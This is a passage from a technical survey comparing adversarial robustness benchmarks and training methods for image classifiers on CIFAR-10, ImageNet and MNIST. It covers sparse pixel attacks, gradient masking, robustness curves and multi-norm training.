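| Debenedetti and colleagues, XCiT-S12, ℓ∞ | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

Two of the three ℓ∞-trained convolutional networks score below the ordinary one at 20 pixels. This is partly because ℓ∞ training lowers clean accuracy, and the score counts images misclassified before the attack as failures. At 50 pixels, these networks' accuracy is between 4.0% and 7.7%.

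XCiT, a transformer, keeps 26.4% at 50 pixels, more than three times as much as the best convolutional network. Results from the σ-zero attack support this difference, with a median of 23 coordinates needed for the XCiT network and only 5 for an ordinary ResNet-18. XCiT was also the strongest of the five ℓ∞-trained networks on CIFAR-10. The cause may be the architecture or the training recipe, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed specifically for transformers. No experiment here tests the two separately.

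XCiT was also harder to attack. At 50 pixels, its accuracy was 40.3% under Sparse-RS, 30.5% under the better variant of sparse-PGD, and 28.4% under sAA. Combining sAA and GRS lowers this to 23.4%, three points below GRS alone, which suggests that a longer search would find more adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking in networks trained on sparse attacks

Networks trained on sparse attacks have the highest robust accuracies at fixed pixel budgets, but their robustness is also the hardest to measure. Zhong and Liu used Croce and Hein's method to retrain a network with PGD₀. At 20 pixels, the network kept 56.0% robust accuracy under PGD₀ but 2.9% under Sparse-RS, so the training had protected it against PGD₀ and very little else.

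Their own network sTRADES, which they trained on sparse-PGD, does far better, but the attacks still disagree about it. These are its robust accuracies at 20 pixels in the GRS experiments:

| Attack on sTRADES | Uses gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | Yes | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | Yes | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | Yes | 84.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Yes | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | No | 61.4% |
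| sAA | In two of three members | 61.3% |
| GRS | For proposals only | 58.0% |
| sAA and GRS together | – | 56.3% |

An evaluation using only gradient attacks would have put the robust accuracy of sTRADES at 80% or more. A random search that uses no gradients brings it almost 20 points lower, and the two sparse-PGD runs in sAA then reduce it hardly any further.

Zhong and Liu attribute masking in sparse tests to the non-convex budget, because returning to k pixels after a step can move an attack far from the gradient's direction. But the budget is non-convex for every network, and sparse-PGD still beats Sparse-RS on most of the ℓ2-trained ones. The gradients of sTRADES are themselves misleading. The rank correlation between the predicted and true benefit of adding a pixel is −0.17, so pixels with a high predicted benefit tend to be worse than average. The colour ranked highest by the gradient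 is the best of the eight only 11% of the time, slightly less than chance.

None of the measurements on single exchanges favours using the gradient on this network, yet GRS beats Sparse-RS there by more than three points, and removing the gradient from the proposals weakens the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain this discrepancy.

Some of the failures come from an attack's settings. On two networks trained on sparse-PGD, σ-zero's default settings left robust accuracies of 87.6% and 81.5% with a budget of 24 coordinates. Raising the smoothing constant σ from 0.001 to 1 and lowering the initial threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced them to 55.2% and 45.4%, although Cinà and colleagues present the attack as needing no tuning.

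Another of Zhong and Liu's experiments implies that even 56.3% is too high an estimate of sTRADES's robust accuracy. They attacked their network with two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, placed anywhere and filled with any colours. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every such perturbation also fits a budget of 20 pixels. But the patch version of sAA reduced robust accuracy to 46.7%, while the version that could change any 20 pixels reduced it only to 61.7%. The less restricted search therefore missed adversarial examples within the 20-pixel budget for at least 15% of the test images.

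The patches probably helped by narrowing the search, because there are only about 400,000 ways to place two of them on a CIFAR-10 image. The true robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels is at most about 47%, and nobody has shown that it is close to that. Training on sparse attacks may still have improved robustness a great deal, since Zhong and Liu's ordinary network scored 0.0% at the same budget. But pixel attacks are clearly less mature than the ℓ∞ attacks in AutoAttack.

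### Pixel budgets and norm budgets have no common scale

It is tempting to set a robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 beside one of 5% at 20 pixels and conclude that a network is weaker against sparse attacks than against dense ones. The numbers do not support this, because neither budget is larger than the other in any general sense:

| Largest possible size on CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels, any colours | 8/255 in every coordinate |
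|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | 7.7 | 1.74 |
| ℓ1 | 60 | 96.4 |
| Pixels changed | 20 | 1,024 |

The sparse attacker has the larger budget in the first two rows and the smaller one in the last two. Choosing a different k would also have changed the conclusion, since the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network is 45.2% at 5 pixels and 0.4% at 30. Budgets of 8/255 and 10 pixels both reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to about zero, but so would any larger budget, so calibrating the budgets on such a network does not help. Norms also do not measure which of the two kinds of change an attacker is more likely to make or a person is more likely to notice.

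Comparing networks at the same pixel budget k is sounder, but the result still depends on k and on the attack. Under the GRS variant, Sehwag and colleagues' ℓ2-trained network leads Gowal and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained one by 14 points at 5 pixels and by 2 points at 20. Under sAA, it trails by 1.6 points at 20 pixels. Under sAA and GRS combined, the two networks have accuracies of 3.9% and 3.8%.

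## Benchmarks that test the same models under several norms

The robustness ranking of two networks can reverse when the pixel budget changes from 5 to 20, or when the budget changes in any other norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whole robustness curves instead of single scores. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. In their ℓ0 results, the perturbation size is the number of changed coordinates, not pixels.

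### Measuring a whole curve

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that a minimum-norm attack finds for image x, or zero if the network already misclassifies the image. Robust accuracy at any budget ε is then the share of images with a d(x) above ε:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\,[\,d(x) > \epsilon\,] .$$

If four images have distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1.

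An attack can overestimate d(x) but never underestimate it, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. To lower the measured curve as far as possible, Scionis and colleagues assembled seven attacks, including σ-zero, FMN and a new minimum-norm version of AutoAttack's APGD. They ran most of them from several random starting points, and also aimed them at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation from any run. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier, the lowest curve that this collection of attacks can produce.

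Running everything on every new network would be expensive, so they looked for cheaper combinations. As a yardstick they used the attack optimality index from *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences. The index compares the area that an attack removes from under the clean-accuracy line with the area that all the attacks together remove:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A_{*}} .$$

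Here A_a is the area under the curve for attack a, A_* is the area under the attack frontier, and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A greedy procedure builds the combination, starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding computation where it raises the index most per query (one forward or backward pass through the network). It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues built the combinations on 17 of the networks and checked them on the other 13, where the average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

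They also compared the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack at its usual budgets. The combinations found an equal or lower robust accuracy for 29 of the 30 networks under ℓ2, 20 under ℓ1 and 13 under ℓ∞. The largest difference was under ℓ2, on an ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the combinations, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for almost a quarter of the images it counted as robust. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 networks used for checking.

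The new combinations look even better when Scionis and colleagues compare whole curves, but that comparison is less fair. They ran AutoAttack at only ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens out as the budget grows, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

### CIFAR-10 networks outside their training norm

The AutoAttack results show how much robustness carries over between norms. Each network faced the same three tests on 1,000 images, whatever norm its developers had trained it for. (Gowal and colleagues have two networks in the collection, here A and B, and Zhong and Liu's two networks differ in their training loss.)

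| CIFAR-10 network | Trained against | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| Gowal and colleagues, A | ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 9.5% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| Pang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 8.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 14.7% | 67.3% | 61.9% |
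| Gowal and colleagues, B | ℓ∞ | 11.1% | 65.8% | 58.6% |
| Chen and Lee | ℓ∞ | 10.7% | 64.9% | 57.9% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| Addepalli and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 16.5% | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| Stutz and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Augustin and colleagues | ℓ2 | 31.0% | 73.4% | 37.6% |
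| Sehwag and colleagues | ℓ2 | 34.4% | 73.3% | 39.2% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ℓ2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| Zhong and Liu, TRADES | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Zhong and Liu, PGD | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Apart from Stutz and colleagues' network, the ℓ∞-trained networks keep 58% to 71% robust accuracy under ℓ2 but only 5% to 17% under ℓ1. They are weak against ℓ1 attacks compared with other networks tested at the same ℓ1 budget. Jiang and colleagues' ℓ1-trained network keeps 52.0%, and even the ℓ2-trained networks, which were not trained on ℓ1 attacks, keep between 26.2% and 43.1%. The drop from ℓ2 to ℓ1 does not show this weakness by itself, because the budgets for the two norms have no common scale.

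Among the eleven ℓ∞-trained networks, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 scores are only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of about 0.14. The networks from Addepalli et al. and Engstrom et al. have nearly the same ℓ∞ robust accuracy, but the Addepalli network withstands ℓ1 attacks on three and a half times as many images.

The two ℓ0-trained networks are robust to the narrowest range of attacks. Their accuracy falls to 0.0% under ℓ∞ and nearly to zero under ℓ1. They were trained against attacks that could completely change up to 120 pixels, but this did not make them robust to faint changes across the whole picture.

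Scionis and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but it cannot exceed the lowest of a network's three scores. Wang and colleagues' network, which ties for first in the ℓ∞ column, therefore has a union accuracy of at most 11.3%. The highest such limit is 43.1%, for Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's ℓ2-trained network. That network also scores higher in all three columns than the one Maini and colleagues trained against all three norms. The two networks come from different training recipes, so the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to the choice of norm.

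### A network that scores zero everywhere

The zeros for Stutz and colleagues' network probably arise because the benchmark leaves out half of the defence, though they look like a failure of the defence itself. Scionis and colleagues do not comment on them. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained their network to become unsure about a perturbed image rather than to classify it correctly, so that the system could refuse to answer.

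During training, the target for a perturbed image mixes the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ. The weight shrinks as the perturbation grows:

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10} .$$

λ is 0.35 at a tenth of the budget and 0.001 at half the budget. When λ is 0.001, the target probability is 10.1% for the correct class and 10.0% for each of the other nine. A network that has learned this target gives the correct class only a slightly higher probability than the others, so an attacker can easily make another class score higher.

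The finished system rejects any image on which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the error rate was 95.0% without rejection and 63.0% with it. A test that looks only at the highest-scoring class measures the error rate without rejection.

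With rejection allowed, the same method is among the better ones outside its training norm. The table gives the CIFAR-10 error rate among images that pass the rejection threshold, using the strongest result from seven attacks. Both the ordinary adversarial training in the second column and Stutz and colleagues' method used ℓ∞ attacks on half of each batch. All three networks could reject images.

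| Attack budget | Adversarial training | Maini and colleagues | Stutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 62.7% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.4% | 88.5% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 98.4% | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Stutz and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget four times the usual one and an ℓ1 budget twice the usual one, so their results are better than they may look. The results are also less certain than those for ordinary networks. On a dataset of house-number photographs, the most effective single attack run against their network produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because the extra runs against their network found so many new adversarial examples, further attacks would probably find more.

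### ImageNet networks

The ImageNet results support a more favourable view of single-norm tests. All ten networks had ℓ∞ training, and the AutoAttack results on 1,000 images were as follows:

| ImageNet network | ℓ1, 40 | ℓ2, 3.0 | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, A | 40.9% | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| Singh and colleagues, B | 36.1% | 31.6% | 53.8% |
| Singh and colleagues, C | 35.2% | 31.4% | 53.0% |
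| Debenedetti and colleagues | 36.0% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 34.5% | 20.3% | 53.9% |
| Chen and Lee | 8.6% | 6.5% | 45.2% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 6.8% | 4.3% | 32.2% |
| Wong and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| Salman and colleagues, A | 3.0% | 2.2% | 39.1% |
| Salman and colleagues, B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 29.5% |

The five most robust networks under ℓ∞ are also the five most robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2, where they lead by a wide margin. The rank correlation between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness is about 0.76, compared with 0.14 for the CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same norm.

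Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the two groups. Among the leading five, the network that is best under ℓ∞ is the worst under ℓ1. The ℓ∞ scores also barely show where one group ends and the other begins. Debenedetti and colleagues' network leads Chen and Lee's by only 0.8 points (eight images out of 1,000) under ℓ∞, but has four times the robust accuracy under both ℓ1 and ℓ2.

All ten networks were trained for ℓ∞ robustness, so the training norm cannot explain the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues used a vision transformer with its own training recipe, and Singh and colleagues changed both architecture and training. Either change could have made the networks more robust under several norms. Because the comparison includes only ℓ∞-trained networks, it cannot show whether training for ℓ1 or ℓ0 robustness on ImageNet would reduce ℓ∞ robustness, as it did on CIFAR-10.

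### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues summarise each curve in one number. They first build a defence frontier. For every image, they take the largest distance d(x) that any network in the collection achieved, as if one could consult the best network for each image separately. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a network f is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under this frontier:

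$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} \rho_f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} \rho_{\mathrm{def}}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon} ,$$

where ε_def is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

The formula has a simpler meaning than the integrals suggest. An image with distance d(x) counts as robust at every budget from zero up to d(x), so it adds exactly d(x)/|D| to the area. The area under a curve is therefore the average distance, and

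$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d_f(x)}{\sum_x \max_g d_g(x)} ,$$

with the maximum taken over all networks g in the collection. Suppose there are two networks and three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Sum | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 71% |
| Network B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 53% |
| Frontier | 6 | 3 | 8 | 17 | – |

If a third network achieves a distance of 9 on image 2, the frontier's sum rises to 23, and the scores of A and B fall to 52% and 39% although neither network has changed. DOI scores therefore depend on the collection. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and try to contain it by publishing a fixed reference set. Adding networks cannot change the order of A and B, because both scores have the same denominator.

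With the DOI, evaluators don't have to choose a single budget, but they still have to decide which budgets matter. The DOI gives every budget up to ε_def the same weight, including budgets well above the usual ones, where a perturbation may change what the picture shows. An image that is misclassified only under a very large perturbation can therefore outweigh several that are misclassified under small ones. Robustness at small budgets also counts towards the score. The two ℓ0-trained networks have 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, so their ℓ∞ DOI scores of 10.3% and 13.5% come entirely from smaller budgets.

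### Rankings that change with the norm

The next table gives the position of eight CIFAR-10 networks among the 20, with the DOI in brackets.

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, A | ℓ∞ | 13 (36.0%) | 14 (25.5%) | 16 (54.2%) | 1 (87.7%) |
| Wang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 12 (36.3%) | 10 (28.0%) | 8 (59.5%) | 3 (83.7%) |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 8 (41.2%) | 7 (31.6%) | 6 (60.5%) | 6 (78.0%) |
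| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ∞ | 19 (23.5%) | 16 (24.2%) | 13 (56.4%) | 9 (70.7%) |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 5 (50.1%) | 2 (64.1%) | 1 (82.0%) | 12 (54.5%) |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 3 (63.4%) | 1 (81.9%) | 3 (73.9%) | 16 (43.3%) |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 (64.6%) | 3 (60.0%) | 7 (60.4%) | 15 (45.6%) |
| Zhong and Liu, TRADES | ℓ0 | 1 (72.2%) | 18 (17.3%) | 18 (19.9%) | 18 (13.5%) |

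The network that ranks first under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half under the other three norms. ℓ∞ training alone does not explain its low ℓ2 rank, since nine of the other eleven ℓ∞-trained networks rank above it. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because positions 6 to 16 under ℓ2 span only about six percentage points.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's two networks give a cleaner comparison because both use the ResNet-18 architecture. The ℓ2-trained network scores much higher than the other under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 16 points lower under ℓ∞.

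On ImageNet, the top five networks at the AutoAttack budgets are also the top five by DOI under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, Chen and Lee's network has a higher DOI than Debenedetti and colleagues', 74.1% to 65.9%, although it scores slightly lower at 4/255. The same five networks therefore lead under every norm at the usual budgets, but not quite over whole curves.

### Curves that cross

The order changes like this when two robustness curves cross. One network may classify more images correctly at small budgets, but its accuracy then falls faster than the other's. For example, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' network leads Maini and colleagues' by about 12 points, 71.1% to 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reverses, and over the whole curve Maini and colleagues' network is marginally ahead, with a DOI of 60.4% against 59.5%. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network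 leads Chen and Lee's by almost nine points at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but their curves also cross at larger budgets.

First place under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 also depends on the perturbation budget, because the accuracy curves cross. Gowal and colleagues' network A is third at 8/255, 1.3 points behind the two leaders, but the area under its curve is larger than either of theirs, so it must be ahead of each of them at some other budget.

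Scionis and colleagues recalculated the AutoAttack ranking at a series of budgets to see how common ranking changes are. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable, because the ranking approaches the order of clean accuracy at very small budgets, and only a few images separate the networks at very large ones. The large reversals near the usual budgets are a bigger problem for a leaderboard, since a modest change in ε would have produced a different winner.

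The DOI also doesn't show where two networks' curves cross. Two networks have similar scores, 60.4% and 59.5%, although one is much better at a budget of 0.5 and the other at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their application, which the area alone doesn't show.

Curves can also save computation. More queries can only lower a network's measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues would reject a new network without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's. In their example, Maini and colleagues' network is below Gowal and colleagues' network A at every ℓ∞ budget. This rule is sensible when the gap is wide, but it does not prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack outside the collection might lower it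 below the new one's.

### Sparse scores and missing black-box attacks

All seven attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* use gradients and have access to the network's weights. Scionis and colleagues state that the attacks are therefore unreliable against defences that hide or distort gradients. The problem matters most for the ℓ0 ranking, where Zhong and Liu's TRADES network comes first.

In the GRS experiments, a random search was far stronger than any gradient attack against a TRADES network that Zhong and Liu had trained on sparse attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* includes no random search in its ℓ0 combinations and relies mainly on σ-zero with its default settings, which was also too weak against networks trained on sparse attacks. The network's first place may therefore be due partly to its robustness and partly to the weakness of the attacks.

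The benchmark's own results hint at this. At 4,000 queries, the attack optimality index for Zhong and Liu's two networks was 91.1% and 92.5%, the lowest of all 30 under ℓ0. At 12,000 queries, it rose to about 98%. The index compares the combination only with the other gradient attacks in the collection, so it would be just as high if they all failed on the same images. With the same increase in queries, the PGD-trained network's DOI fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, and the network dropped from third place to fourth.

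An overestimate for one network also affects the others' scores. If the distances for the TRADES network are too large, the ℓ0 frontier is too high, and every other network's ℓ0 DOI is too low. Only two of the 20 networks are ℓ0-trained and one is ℓ1-trained, and none of these three is on ImageNet, so the frontier depends heavily on these few.

### One score for nine kinds of attack

Scionis and colleagues give a separate ranking for each norm. An earlier benchmark, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), combined several kinds of attack into one score. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks with nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. Three of the attack types limit the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and none limits ℓ0. The other six shift colours, move pixels slightly, warp the image elastically, change its compressed JPEG data under one of two norms, or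 limit LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed from a neural network's internal features.

The strengths of these attacks have no natural common scale, so Dai and colleagues used a specialist for comparison. For each attack P, they trained a ResNet-18 against that very attack and measured its accuracy acc*(P). The competitiveness ratio of a network h is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)} .$$

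If a network has 30% accuracy where the specialist has 60%, its ratio is 50. A large network can score above 100 because the specialists are all small networks.

The highest average ratio over the 180 attacks was 67.76, for a network that Madaan and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with additional data. A network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks alone, with a million synthetic images, reached 65.44. When networks were ranked by their worst attack, the highest ratio was only 3.30.

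Since acc*(P) cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that even this network had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under one of the attacks. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so Dai and colleagues describe every network as worse than guessing in the worst case. The comparison is correct but less dramatic than it sounds, because changing the picture cannot affect a random guess, while a strong enough attack can reduce any real classifier's accuracy to zero. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy partly allows for this, because the ratio stays low only if the specialist did much better on the same attack.

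The gaps were largest on the warping attacks. No network had an average ratio above 38.48 on elastic attacks, or above 50.35 on the attack that moves individual pixels. In separate training experiments with LPIPS-limited attacks, longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one, and additional synthetic images raised only the average. Larger ResNets did not do better than smaller ones.

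Dai and colleagues said they planned to add more networks, attacks and image datasets, but noted that the resources needed for the evaluation made it difficult to include ImageNet. In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still listed the same nine attack types and only CIFAR-10, and showed no date for its latest update. The benchmark has evidently not expanded as planned, though someone may still be maintaining it.

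### Attacks that no one trained against

Two quite different versions of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for unforeseen attacks, share the title *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The first, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), added four new attacks (JPEG changes, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise) to ℓ1 and elastic attacks. Defenders may not train on any of the six. As in MultiRobustBench, a network's score for each attack is its accuracy relative to that of specially trained networks. ImageNet-UA measures this over six attack strengths.

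Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on a hundred ImageNet classes. Three of the ℓ∞-trained ones show how an improvement in one norm can go along with a loss elsewhere:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Score under ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score under the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Increasing the perturbation budget used in training up to 4/255 improved both the ℓ∞ score and the unforeseen score. Increasing it further to 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score by another 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost five. The best ℓ2-trained network had an unforeseen score of 50.7, well above that of any ℓ∞-trained network.

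*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents the later version, which has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and uses all thousand classes. Each attack draws something over the picture or distorts it, and PGD adjusts the attack's settings. In the "wood" attack, for example, PGD adjusts the rings of a wood-grain pattern. A norm limits the settings, not the change to the pixels. The main score is plain average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength, so it is not comparable with Kang and colleagues' scores.

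| ImageNet network | Accuracy under ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average under eight attacks | JPEG attack | Kaleidoscope attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained at 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained at 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞-trained at 4/255 | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
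| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues find that robustness to norm-bounded attacks correlates with robustness to unforeseen attacks across all their networks, but some networks handle unforeseen attacks well without being very robust to norm-bounded ones. An ordinary ConvNeXt-V2 with no ℓ∞ robustness scores within about three points of an ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt on unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, has the highest average score on these attacks, though it is not particularly robust under ℓ∞.

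They also recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline, because the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.0%. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2-trained network leads 45.8% to 41.5%, but with many generated training images and smaller training budgets, the two norms are nearly equal, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

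*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, February 2024) is a later version of the same ImageNet-UA work under a new title, and it again presents eighteen new attacks.

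## Training for one norm or several and testing under the rest

Published networks differ in architecture, data and training recipe as well as training norm, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the norm. A training experiment can remove most of these other differences by keeping the architecture and data fixed and changing only the attack.

Croce and Hein did this on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. They trained it from scratch at the usual budgets (8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1) and averaged the results over three runs:

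| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 training raised ℓ1 accuracy by 53 points and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 26. Architecture and data were the same, so the training attack must have caused these changes. All three networks kept at least 59% accuracy under ℓ2, whichever norm they were trained for.

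Croce and Hein repeated the comparison with a larger network and an ℓ0 attack. Robust accuracy was 0.1% without adversarial training, 7.3% after ℓ∞ training, 13.2% after ℓ2 training and 40.9% after ℓ1 training. This is better evidence that ℓ1 training helps against sparse changes than the earlier comparison of public models, whose training recipes also differed.

The result still depends on how good the training attack is. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also trained a PreAct ResNet-18 against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12. Their network resisted the PGD attack used in training reasonably well, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added gradient-free attacks. Judged by this network alone, ℓ1 training would seem not to protect even against ℓ1 attacks.

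### Training on the average or the worst attack

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh introduced two ways to train against several norms. Both run a separate attack for each norm p, which gives a perturbation δₚ. The "max" strategy trains on whichever perturbation has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all n of them:

$$L_{\max} = \max_p L(f(x+\delta_p),y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac1n\sum_p L(f(x+\delta_p),y).$$

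Training time rises in proportion to the number of norms, so training against three takes about three times as long as training against one.

On MNIST, the budgets were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2:

| MNIST network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1-trained | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2-trained | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
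| avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If there were no trade-off, one network could match each specialist in its own norm. Its union accuracy could then reach 71.8%, the lowest of the specialists' scores, provided the different attacks broke the same images. The max network's union accuracy is 19 points lower.

Gradient masking explains part of the shortfall. Both multi-norm networks learned the same threshold filters as the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, and these filters deprive gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks of a useful gradient. The training loss measured with these attacks is therefore low, so training does little more to improve ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness. The ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, although it was far less robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations.

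Results were better on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh used only two norms, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. Both budgets are well below the usual values, so the scores are not comparable with later ones.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1-trained | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
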